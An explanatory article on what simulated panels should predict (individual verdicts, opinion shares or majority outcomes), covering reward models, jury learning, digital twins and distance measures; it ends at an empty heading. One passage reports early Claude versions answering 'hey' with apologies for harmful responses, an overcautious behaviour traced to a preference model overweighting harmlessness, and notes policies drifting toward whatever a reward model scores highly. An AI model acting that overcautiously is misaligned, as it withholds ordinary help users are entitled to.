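# What a Simulated Panel Should Predict: Individual Verdicts, Opinion Distributions or Majority Outcomes

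## Three things a simulated panel can predict

A panel is a group of people, often chosen to represent a wider public, who each judge the same cases. A simulated panel is a model that predicts how such a group would judge cases it has not yet judged. In AI development, the cases are usually replies from an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. A member's judgment of one case is a verdict, which can be a word such as "acceptable", a score from 1 to 5, or a preference for one reply over another. The builder of a simulated panel can aim to predict each member's verdict, how verdicts divide across the group, or the single decision the group would reach under a voting rule. This choice affects what data the builder has to collect and what an AI system trained on the predictions will learn.

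People tried to predict groups long before they tried to predict individuals. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) starts the history in 1662 with John Graunt, who studied London's weekly bills of mortality and saw that deaths followed regular patterns in aggregate, although no one could predict a single death. The Simulmatics Corporation, founded in 1959, sorted American voters into types, predicted how each type would respond, and advised John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign. Early simulations with large language models also aimed to predict groups. In Dahiya's account, Argyle and colleagues gave a model the social and demographic backgrounds of real people and recovered the spread of opinion in many subgroups, but did not check whether the model matched any one person. Park and colleagues later simulated 1,052 people individually, using a two-hour interview with each person and surveys.

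### Why developers ask people, and why the answers run out

A more capable model gets more answers right when a task has right answers, but requests that touch on ethics or politics are different. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's explanation of its public document on how its models should behave, says that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs between values to make, and that many requests have no morally correct answer on which everyone can agree. Someone therefore has to choose, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing consensus that the developers of language models should not make these choices alone.

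Their paper concerns an exercise that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform for deliberation, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, an average of 34 votes per person. Polis identified two opinion groups among the voters, and Anthropic kept the statements that passed a consensus threshold in both. Staff reworded these as principles and trained a small model to follow them. People who tried this model found it as helpful and harmless as a matching model trained on principles Anthropic wrote, and it showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes.

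OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people to judge replies instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on value-laden subjects, ranking four possible replies to each prompt and explaining their ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Spec. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

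Human verdicts are scarce. No participant in the OpenAI exercise saw more than 20 prompts, and the dataset later released from it, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), covers 986. About 98 percent of the possible pairs of participant and prompt therefore have no verdict. Larger collections have the same problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) had people in five countries make 233,319 comparisons between replies, but ten or more people judged the same set of replies in only about 2,600 instances. New cases also keep arriving. OpenAI notes that real use includes many rare situations that appear only at scale, and no training process can cover them all.

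A model can learn from existing verdicts how they depend on the text of a case and, in some designs, on who is judging, then predict the missing ones. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built such a system, *Venire*, for volunteer moderators on Reddit. In two earlier audits, pairs of moderators reviewing the same comment had disagreed 13 and 23 percent of the time, but a panel vote on every comment would have taken far more work than the teams could spare. Venire predicts how each moderator would respond to a new comment and recommends a panel vote when it predicts a split. On a large set of comments rated for toxicity, sending a third of the cases to a panel gave roughly the same consistency as sending them all. On a smaller set built around a real community rule, reaching that consistency required sending 60 percent.

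### One table, three targets

Suppose a user asks an assistant to help her write a letter telling her elderly father that she will no longer visit or care for him. The assistant writes the letter without commenting on her decision. A panel of 100 people judges whether this reply is acceptable; 60 say yes and 40 say no. This is case A in the table below, which also includes two other cases.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
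|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes |
| … | … | … | … |
| Member 100 | no | no | yes |
| **Share saying yes** | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| **Majority decision** | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

The individual target is a single cell, the verdict of an identified member on one case, such as member 3's "no" on case A. The distribution target is the share of the panel giving each possible verdict on a case, which for case A is 60 percent yes and 40 percent no. A scale of 1 to 5 would give five shares to predict. The outcome target is the entry in the bottom row. It exists only once someone has stated an aggregation rule, which turns many verdicts into one decision or score. The rule here is a simple majority.

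In symbols, let v(i, j) be 1 if member i finds case j acceptable and 0 otherwise. The share saying yes is

p(j) = [v(1, j) + v(2, j) + … + v(100, j)] / 100,

and the majority decision is "acceptable" when p(j) is greater than 1/2. Anyone who has the cells can therefore work out the shares, and anyone who has the shares can work out the majority. Neither step works in reverse.

A 60 percent share doesn't show which 60 people out of 100 were in the majority, and there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ possibilities. If cases A and B both have 40 dissenters, the shares don't show whether the same 40 people lost both times or 80 different people lost once each. To check for a permanent minority, one needs each person's verdict in each case. Dahiya, who works for a company that sells audience simulations, similarly concludes from studies of simulated survey respondents that a good fit to the aggregate does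 not guarantee accurate relationships among individual answers, which an analysis may depend on.

The majority decision contains even less information. The result is "acceptable" for any number of yes votes from 51 to 100, so cases A and C look identical in the bottom row, although 40 people objected to one reply and five to the other.

Individual verdicts can be counted to get the distribution and the outcome, but the best choice of what to predict often depends on the available data. Koshy and colleagues explain that models of individual judges generally need to know who gave each verdict, but can learn from cases that only one person judged. Models that predict disagreement directly need several verdicts on each case, but don't need to know who gave them. A log of past decisions can be enough to predict the outcome. Earlier researchers, for example, trained models on Reddit's history to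 predict which comments a community would remove.

Individual verdicts can also be harder to predict than average ones. Hitzig and colleagues scored replies using criteria that OpenAI's participants had written and rated, then asked 982 people to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. When the scores put one reply above another, an individual rater agreed a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the raters' average ranking on about 75 percent of pairs. Part of that gap was unavoidable because each reply had the same score for every rater, so when two raters disagreed about a pair, the scores could match only one of them.

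### Reward models and policies

Much of the interest in predicting verdicts comes from the use of reward models to train assistants. A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, which should be higher for replies that people would prefer. Developers commonly build one from a preference dataset, in which, as Zhang and colleagues describe, people pick their preferred reply to a prompt from a small set. The developers adjust the model until the replies people picked tend to score above the ones they passed over. It can then score replies that nobody has read. In that sense it is a simple simulated panel, though it usually gives only one number per reply and doesn't indicate who would object. Its scores also depend on which replies people had to choose from. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies from current language models, a set included a reply expressing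 traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average. A dataset built from such sets would contain little information about what people who hold those values want.

A policy is the model that developers are training, treated as a probability distribution over replies. Given the daughter's request, a policy might write the letter without comment 70 percent of the time, suggest a conversation with her father first 25 percent of the time, and refuse 5 percent of the time. In each round of training, the policy generates replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Over many rounds, the probabilities shift toward replies that the reward model scores highly, whether or not people would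 like them.

Anthropic ran into this in its 2023 exercise. Early versions of its models answered "hey" by apologising for previous inappropriate and harmful responses. Anthropic traced the behaviour to the preference model, its term for the reward model. So much of the training data was about harmlessness that the preference model rewarded harmless replies much more than helpful ones, and the policy learned to favour harmlessness too. Staff reduced the weight of those examples and got a better balance between the two.

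The choice of target can affect the trained model in the same way. For case A, a simulated panel could give a score of 0.6, the share who accept the reply, or a score of 1, the majority's decision. A developer who wants a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does, a property called distributional pluralism, needs the shares and cannot recover them from majority decisions.

### Who sits on the panel, and which rule applies

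Choosing what to predict does not settle who should be on the panel or how to aggregate their verdicts. Anthropic recruited a sample meant to represent American adults by age, gender, income and geography, but admitted only people who had recently both discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because participants in unscreened pilots had submitted off-topic statements. OpenAI's participants came from many more countries and had to read English. A different panel might split 45 to 55 on the daughter's letter, giving new individual verdicts, new shares and a new majority decision. A builder could still try to predict any of the three, but even a perfect prediction would describe the wrong people if the panel were poorly chosen.

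The rule matters most for the outcome target. In case A, 60 votes are enough to accept the reply under a simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. The overall share of votes determines a majority decision, but some rules depend on more than that. Suppose the panel consists of two opinion groups of 50, and 45 members of the first group accept the reply but only 15 of the second do. The reply still passes by majority, but it fails under a rule like Anthropic's, which requires consensus within each group. The overall figure of 60 percent isn't enough to predict that failure.

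There may also be no fixed rule for turning verdicts into an outcome. Koshy and colleagues showed moderators two designs for Venire. In one, a set number of moderators voted and the majority decided. In the other, moderators could see each other's suggestions, but any one of them could make the final decision and weigh the suggestions as they saw fit. The verdicts do not determine the outcome under the second design, so a model would have to predict how the moderator who makes the final decision uses them.

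Hitzig and colleagues hold that there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences. Some methods favour consensus, others favour the majority view, and some give extra weight to a few people who care strongly. The choice affects the result even in a small exercise. Participants in Anthropic's project proposed both that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Anthropic left both statements out of the public's constitution because the two opinion groups did not agree on either.

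## Predicting each member's verdict

For the individual target, a model can rarely be certain what a member will say, so the exact quantity to predict is a probability:

q(i, j) = Pr[ v(i, j) = 1 | x(j), z(i) ].

As before, v(i, j) is 1 if member i finds case j acceptable. The text of the case is x(j), and z(i) is the information the model has about the member. A model might assign a probability of 0.3 to member 3 finding the daughter's letter acceptable. If the model is calibrated, about 30 percent of the verdicts to which it assigns 0.3 will be "acceptable". If members rate cases from 1 to 5 instead, the model predicts five probabilities that add up to 1.

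Many systems return a single score for each member. If training penalises squared errors, the best single score is the average of the verdicts the member might give. A predicted 3 can then describe a member who would certainly say 3, or one who is equally likely to say 1 or 5.

### What a model may know about a person

The information in z(i) can be an identifier, a set of past verdicts, demographic facts or the transcript of a long interview. An identifier such as "member 72" is useful only when the training data link it to verdicts, so that the model can learn that member 72 is strict in general, or lenient about insults and strict about sex.

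In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared some of these kinds of information. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model, on five datasets of ratings. Four covered the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment of short texts, and the fifth covered the safety of conversations with an AI. The datasets contained 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people in total. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, the rater's identifier, or both.

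On new texts from familiar raters, demographic facts improved the predictions a little, and rater identifiers improved them much more. Adding demographics to identifiers made no substantial difference. For raters who were not in the training data, neither kind of information gave a meaningful gain over the text alone, even when the two were combined. Much of the apparent benefit of demographics came from raters with a unique combination of attributes. If a dataset includes only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description works as an identifier.

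To predict particular members, a builder should therefore collect their verdicts before their demographic data. The experiment also gives little reason to expect good predictions for someone who has supplied only those four facts.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) described an early system for predicting individuals, before ChatGPT. The researchers wanted developers of toxicity classifiers to decide openly whose judgment should count. Their data came from 17,280 people who had rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Five people rated each comment, and each person rated at least 20. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed with each other 35.9 percent of the time.

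The model represents each comment, person and group as a list of numbers called an embedding. Comment embeddings come from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets. Comments with similar content get similar numbers, so the system can relate a new comment to ones that people have already rated. Each person's embedding captures how that person differs from others in the same groups. The group embeddings, for attributes such as gender, race and political affiliation, pool the ratings of everyone in a group, which helps when an individual has rated only a few comments. A neural network takes all three as input and predicts the person's rating of the comment, accounting for combinations such as a topic that one rater treats severely.

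The developer then describes a jury, usually of twelve, either by setting its makeup, such as six women and six men, or by naming particular people. The system draws real raters who fit the description, predicts each one's rating, and takes the mean, or the majority vote if the task calls for a category. It repeats this many times and reports the result of the median jury. Taking the median limits the effect of an unusual draw or of bad predictions about a few jurors, but it cannot correct an error that affects most of them. The system also reports how often the juries reached each decision, which shows the developer how much the result depends on which raters are drawn.

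Gordon and colleagues tested the individual predictions on 5,000 comments that were not used to train the model. The predicted rating differed from the person's actual rating by 0.61 points on average. The average error was 0.81 points for a version given people's groups but not their identities, and 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody. Adding group membership thus reduced the error by 0.09 points, and adding individual identity reduced it by another 0.20. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 with the standard classifier to 0.65 with the full model.

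Another test covered whole juries, using 550 comments each rated by ten people. The model predicted those ten people's ratings of each comment and averaged them. Its average was 0.27 points from the real one, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

This second comparison favours a model that is given the jurors' identities, because the average of ten ratings depends heavily on which ten people gave them. Suppose that ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1.2 points across the pool. The average of ten randomly chosen raters then has a standard deviation of 1.2/√10, or about 0.38, and will typically land about 0.3 points from the pool's average. A classifier that predicted the pool's average perfectly would still typically miss the jury's average by that amount, because it has no information about whether the ten were strict or lenient. With 1,000 raters the typical gap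 would be 0.03 points, and knowing their identities would hardly help. Gordon and colleagues give the same explanation for their result. Their result is good evidence for modelling individuals when ten known moderators will decide a case, but much weaker evidence when the ten stand in for a large public.

### Digital twins

Since 2022, most attempts to predict individuals have used large language models. A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person, usually because its prompt contains a lot of information about that person.

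The two-hour interviews with 1,052 people mentioned in the first section come from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer asked these Americans for their life stories and their views on current issues. To create a simulated twin of each participant, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the model's prompt. They then compared the twin's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, with the participant's own. In the original version of the study, the twins matched 69 percent of participants' answers, and participants matched 81 percent of their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. The often-quoted figure of 85 percent is the ratio of these two numbers.

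A revision from November 2026 used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added simpler methods for comparison.

| Source of the predicted answer | Share matching the person's real answer |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model with both | 75.2% |
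| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer (second row) reached 75 percent of people's own consistency, while the twin with an interview and survey answers reached 92 percent. That twin covered about two-thirds of the distance from the common-answer baseline to the retest figure, and the twin with demographics covered about a twentieth. Some of the gain came from looking up answers, since the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten. They provide a basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

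*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much less encouraging results. The researchers built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects that included hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. Accuracy for each answer was 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person says 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin says 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

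The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that chance could explain. A model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between twins' and people's answers, calculated across people for each outcome, averaged only 0.197, although this was higher than the 0.145 for twins given only demographic facts.

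The twins were also too much alike. Their answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which is known as under-dispersion. On average, their answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. In a simulated panel, this kind of error would count some of the 40 people who objected to the daughter's letter as supporters, because the model's generic answer would outweigh their personal information.

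Park and colleagues checked for the same faults in their revision. Twins with only demographics behaved as Peng and colleagues had described, agreeing with a generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the real person 61 percent. Twins with interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and with the real person 73 percent. The spread of answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 of the human spread, so the twins still varied less than people did.

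The two studies differ in their models, their information about people and their questions, so the reason for the gap is uncertain, though the choice of questions probably explains part of it. Survey answers help to predict answers to similar questions, but many of the outcomes in the 19 studies were unlike anything the participants had answered before. In the same revision by Park and colleagues, the richer twins predicted choices in economic games no better than a single average for everyone. A twin built from a life-story interview has to extrapolate a lot to predict a member's verdict on a chatbot's letter, and would have to extrapolate less if it were built from the member's verdicts on forty similar replies.

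### High accuracy without individual knowledge

A model can score well on individual verdicts without using any information about individual members. In the three cases in the table in the first section, 60, 60 and 95 of the 100 members said yes. A model that predicts "yes" for every member on every case is right 72 percent of the time, but it misses all 85 dissenting verdicts.

Scores based on distance are even more forgiving, because a guess near the middle of a scale is never very far from the truth. If people's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, predicting 0.5 for everyone gives an accuracy of 0.75 on the measure Peng and colleagues used. Dahiya reports 0.775 on this measure for his company's system, using questions extracted from people's public writing, and for the same reason calls the measure necessary but not sufficient. The 0.775 means little without the score, on the same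 questions, of a model that predicts the same answer for everyone.

Correlation, unlike accuracy, measures whether predictions track the differences between people. Peng and colleagues imagine two demographically similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while better-informed twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so the two pairs are equally accurate, but only the second pair distinguishes the person who feels less in control. Subtracting one point from each prediction in the second pair would make both exactly right, but no such adjustment can separate two people who have the same prediction.

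How a correlation is calculated also matters. Peng and colleagues note that the first version of the study by Park and colleagues correlated answers across questions for each participant, which gives much higher values. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with some statements than with others, so the answers of a model that has learned only this general pattern will correlate well with almost anyone's. Testing whether the model can distinguish between members requires comparing people on the same case.

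Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that if simulated answers match the human distribution exactly, randomly reassigning them among people preserves the match but removes all information about individuals. When they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with twins from the dataset that Peng and colleagues had used, the twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and more information about respondents improved some measures, but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers a researcher would need.

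Averages across people can also hide where a model fails. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each of them. For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 missed people's real scores by 0.50 points on average. Scores drawn at random from a population distribution missed by 0.68, but two smaller models that had read no posts missed by only 0.47. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 points for the quarter of people with the highest scores and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. Half the group scored 4.25 or more, so high guesses were usually close, and most of the error came from people with unusually low scores. The group was small and the models were old by the time of publication, so the study is weak evidence of what the best current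 systems can do. Reporting errors separately for unusual people, as this study does, would suit any simulated panel, because dissenters are often the people its builder most needs to predict.

### What individual predictions make possible

Individual predictions show who is likely to object. Gordon and colleagues argue that a developer facing a split decision usually needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many. For example, nearly every panel member who has cared for a parent might object to the daughter's letter.

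Individual predictions also let a developer change the panel without collecting new verdicts. The developer can give some members more weight or replace them, then add up the predictions into shares, subject to errors discussed in a later section. The panel can even vary by case. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, a news site reserves four of twelve seats for women when a comment appears under an article about women's rights. A welfare function, which combines members' scores into one number, may likewise need each member's score separately.

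A developer can also use predictions of individual verdicts to find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse its decision. Suppose that a comment counts as toxic when the jury's mean rating is above 1, and that the model predicts an average rating of 0.6 for members of one group and 1.8 for members of another. A jury with nine seats for the first group and three for the second has a mean of 0.9, so the comment does not count as toxic. Moving one seat from the first group to the second raises the mean to exactly 1.0, and moving another raises it to 1.1, so changing two of the twelve seats reverses the decision.

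Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for a hypothetical platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data. These juries reached a different decision from a standard classifier in 14 percent of cases. Whether the changed decisions were better depends on whose views ought to count, which the experiment could not settle.

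All these uses rely on accurate predictions for the people who are hardest to predict. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or political views far from the centre. If a developer gives more seats to such a group and the model predicts generic answers for its members, the jury will look more diverse but decide much as it did before. A jury that relies on a small group would also depend on a few people's ratings. The test data for jury learning, for example, included only 54 Hispanic conservative men.

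### When people contradict themselves

A person who judges the same reply differently on Monday and Friday has no single verdict to predict. If most people were like this, there would be few stable individual verdicts to predict, and the apparent differences between members would be noise.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their choice when they see the same moral case again. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs of patients were repeated, with their positions on the screen shuffled so that people would be less likely to recognise them. On uncontroversial pairs in the larger of two experiments, people made their usual choice at least 99 percent of the time. On controversial pairs, across both experiments, they chose differently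 about 10 to 18 percent of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

People were therefore least consistent on the cases where a panel is most useful, but they were far from random. One controversial pair split the choices 53 to 47, yet the average participant made their usual choice 86 percent of the time. Each pair in that experiment appeared up to 20 times, and someone who tossed a coin that many times would get the more frequent side about 59 percent of the time on average. Most of the disagreement was between people with different views, and a model could in principle learn who held which view.

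A verdict's format affects how unstable it looks. In research described in Imperfect Cognitions' *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), people rated whether someone should act in a series of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, then rated them again about a week later. On average, 49 percent of the ratings changed, but only 14 percent changed enough to revise the judgment itself. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. Under the usual statistical model of measurement error, a simulation that predicted everyone's stable view perfectly would correlate at √0.66, or about 0.81, with a single round of answers. If the people in the study by Peng and colleagues were about as consistent, their changes of mind cannot explain a correlation near 0.2.

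Inconsistency also complicates dividing a model's accuracy by people's retest consistency. Suppose a member would accept a certain reply 86 percent of the time, with each verdict independent of the others. Her second verdict would match her first about 76 percent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), but a model that always predicts "acceptable" for her would be right 86 percent of the time. Retest consistency is therefore a useful benchmark, but a model can exceed it, so one that only matches it may still have room to improve.

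A stronger version of the objection holds that some verdicts express no view at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training an assistant on people's preferences, in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They distinguish four kinds of response. A genuine preference is a real attitude, even if it is not fully settled. A constructed preference is one the person puts together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artifact results from a confusing task or careless reading, and a non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of AI replies, one person rated the same routine greeting in reply to a user's "Hello" three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

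The researchers looked for cases where the same person had rated two very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of these cases in PRISM and in 36 percent in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful prompts. The second figure overstates how inconsistent people were, because four of the seven pairs of prompts in PluriHarms differed in ways that should have affected the rating. On the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 71 percent of people's scores stayed within 15 points, and 17 percent moved by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

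Ghafouri and colleagues then read 44 contradictions in PRISM closely and classed 57 percent as non-attitudes and 32 percent as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only contradictions, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Every contradiction about generic content was a non-attitude, while most of those about value-laden content were constructed preferences, which give some information about what the person values.

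Individual raters' contradictions can shift a panel's overall verdict instead of canceling out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm label on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be mechanical, since someone who scores everything above 90 cannot contradict themselves by 15 points. In that case, removing inconsistent raters would remove milder judges along with careless ones. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a builder cannot use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

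The evidence supports predicting the probability of each member's verdict rather than treating one recorded verdict as permanent. A builder can show every member a small set of cases twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for preference datasets, and use the repeats to check the predictions. If a member accepts a reply about half the time, the correct prediction is close to 0.5, and a prediction of 0.95 is wrong even if the next answer is yes.

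## Predicting the spread of opinion

A builder who needs to know how opinion divides, but not who holds which view, can choose the distribution target and predict the shares directly. For the daughter's letter, a hard label would record only "acceptable", while a soft label records 0.6 for "acceptable" and 0.4 for "not acceptable". The builder can train a model on soft labels without data on who gave which answer.

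### Learning shares without names

During training, a model's parameters change to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) compares several losses for soft labels, including the most common one, cross-entropy. If a model gives the daughter's letter a probability s of being acceptable, the cross-entropy losses for the two kinds of label are

hard-label loss = −log s

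soft-label loss = −[0.6 log s + 0.4 log(1 − s)].

The hard-label loss keeps falling as s approaches 1, so it pushes the model toward certainty even though 40 of the 100 people voted no. The soft-label loss is lowest when s is 0.6. Training on the 100 verdicts as separate anonymous examples has the same effect, because the losses on the 60 yes votes and 40 no votes add up to 100 times the soft-label loss.

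One anonymous verdict per case can't reveal how much people disagree. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of letter, and that everyone accepts one kind while 20 percent of people accept the other. Overall, 60 percent of verdicts will be "acceptable", just as if every letter split 60 to 40. Two verdicts per letter would reveal the difference, because the raters would disagree on 16 percent of letters in the mixed collection but on 48 percent if every letter split 60 to 40. Koshy and colleagues cite a proof by Raghu and colleagues that predicting disagreement directly is more accurate than working it out from a predicted probability of "yes". Predicting the distribution of opinion therefore requires several verdicts per case.

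Published opinion surveys often report the share of people who chose each answer. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) took 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, along with the answer shares in 22 groups, such as people living in the South. They gave a language model the question and the group and trained it to assign each answer a probability matching the share of the group that chose it, which did not require any individual's answers.

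### Four ways to measure closeness

Suppose the 100 members rate the daughter's letter from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 5 (clearly acceptable), and two models predict the result.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 10% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Prediction 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Prediction 2 | 25% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 5% |

Let p(k) be the panel's share for rating k, and q(k) the predicted share.

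Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between p(k) and q(k). For Prediction 1 it is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4, and for Prediction 2 it is 0.15 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.3. Many benchmarks use half this number, called total variation distance, which is the fraction of people the prediction assigns to the wrong category.

Wasserstein distance measures how far people must move along the scale, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the actual one. In Prediction 1, 10 percent of people must move from 1 to 2 and another 10 percent from 3 to 4, so the distance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. In Prediction 2, 15 percent must move from 1 to 5, so the distance is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6.

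Jensen-Shannon distance compares the panel and the prediction with the midpoint between them, m(k) = [p(k) + q(k)]/2. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖m) = Σ p(k) log₂[p(k)/m(k)], and is defined as

√{[KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m)]/2}.

The distance is √[(0.043 + 0.041)/2] ≈ 0.20 for Prediction 1 and √[(0.055 + 0.063)/2] ≈ 0.24 for Prediction 2. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020), which collected 100 labels for each example in its dataset, used this distance because it is symmetric and always lies between 0 and 1.

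Cross-entropy is −Σ p(k) log₂ q(k), the same formula as the soft-label loss. It heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to an answer that many people chose, and becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that anyone chose.

| Measure | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wasserstein | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
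| Jensen-Shannon | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.29 | 2.39 | 2.12 |

Prediction 2 scores better on Manhattan distance and worse on the other three measures. It misplaces fewer people, but it turns 15 strong supporters into strong opponents, and only Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart those positions are. Prediction 2 scores worse on Jensen-Shannon distance and cross-entropy because it almost empties a category that 20 percent of the panel chose. Rearranging the five columns would change the Wasserstein distance but not the other measures.

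Wasserstein distance therefore suits rating scales, and Manhattan distance suits answers with no natural order. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, chose their measures this way for a competition on learning from disagreement, after earlier rounds had used cross-entropy. Cross-entropy scores are hard to compare across cases. A perfect prediction for a yes-or-no case that splits 50 to 50 scores 1, while predicting 60 percent yes for a case where everybody said yes scores 0.74, which is lower and so looks better. Subtracting the score of a perfect prediction fixes this and gives the KL divergence that Suh and colleagues used for training.

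A model can also achieve a low distance by hedging. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model predicting about 0.5 everywhere scores well on contested cases because their shares are also near 0.5. The study therefore also checks whether the model is most uncertain on the cases where people are most divided.

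### Small panels give noisy shares

If a fraction p of the public would accept a reply, the share of n randomly chosen raters who accept it has a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)/n]. When p is 60 percent, the standard deviation is about 22 percentage points for five raters and 5 points for 100.

A model scored against a small panel therefore looks worse than it is. If it predicts exactly 60 percent, it will still miss the share among five raters by 17 points on average, compared with 4 points for 100 raters. For squared error, the effect is easy to separate out. If the model predicts q and the panel's observed share is r, the average of (q − r)² over many random panels is

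(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

With five raters, a perfect model scores 0.048, and a model that is wrong by ten points scores 0.058. The noise is the same for both, so the better model will score lower on a test with thousands of cases. With only 20 such cases, however, the worse model would score lower about one time in seven.

With small panels, Manhattan distance can also give a better average score to a model that wrongly predicts no dissent. Suppose 90 percent of the public would accept a reply. Five raters will all accept it 59 percent of the time, so a model that predicts 100 percent misses the observed share by 10 points on average, while one that correctly predicts 90 percent misses by almost 12. With only two possible answers, Wasserstein distance has the same flaw. Squared error and cross-entropy do not, because the true share gets the best average score under both. The datasets in the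 competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues had only about four or five verdicts per item, so the change from cross-entropy to distances also had this drawback.

The number of raters needed depends on the use. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) used about 1,000 labels per example and found that random samples of 15 or 20 gave a distribution very close to the full crowd's on average. But when true support is 60 percent, an estimate from 20 raters still has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. That may be accurate enough for training, where errors average out over many cases, but it is too imprecise for judging a model's prediction on any one case.

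### How well language models predict survey answers

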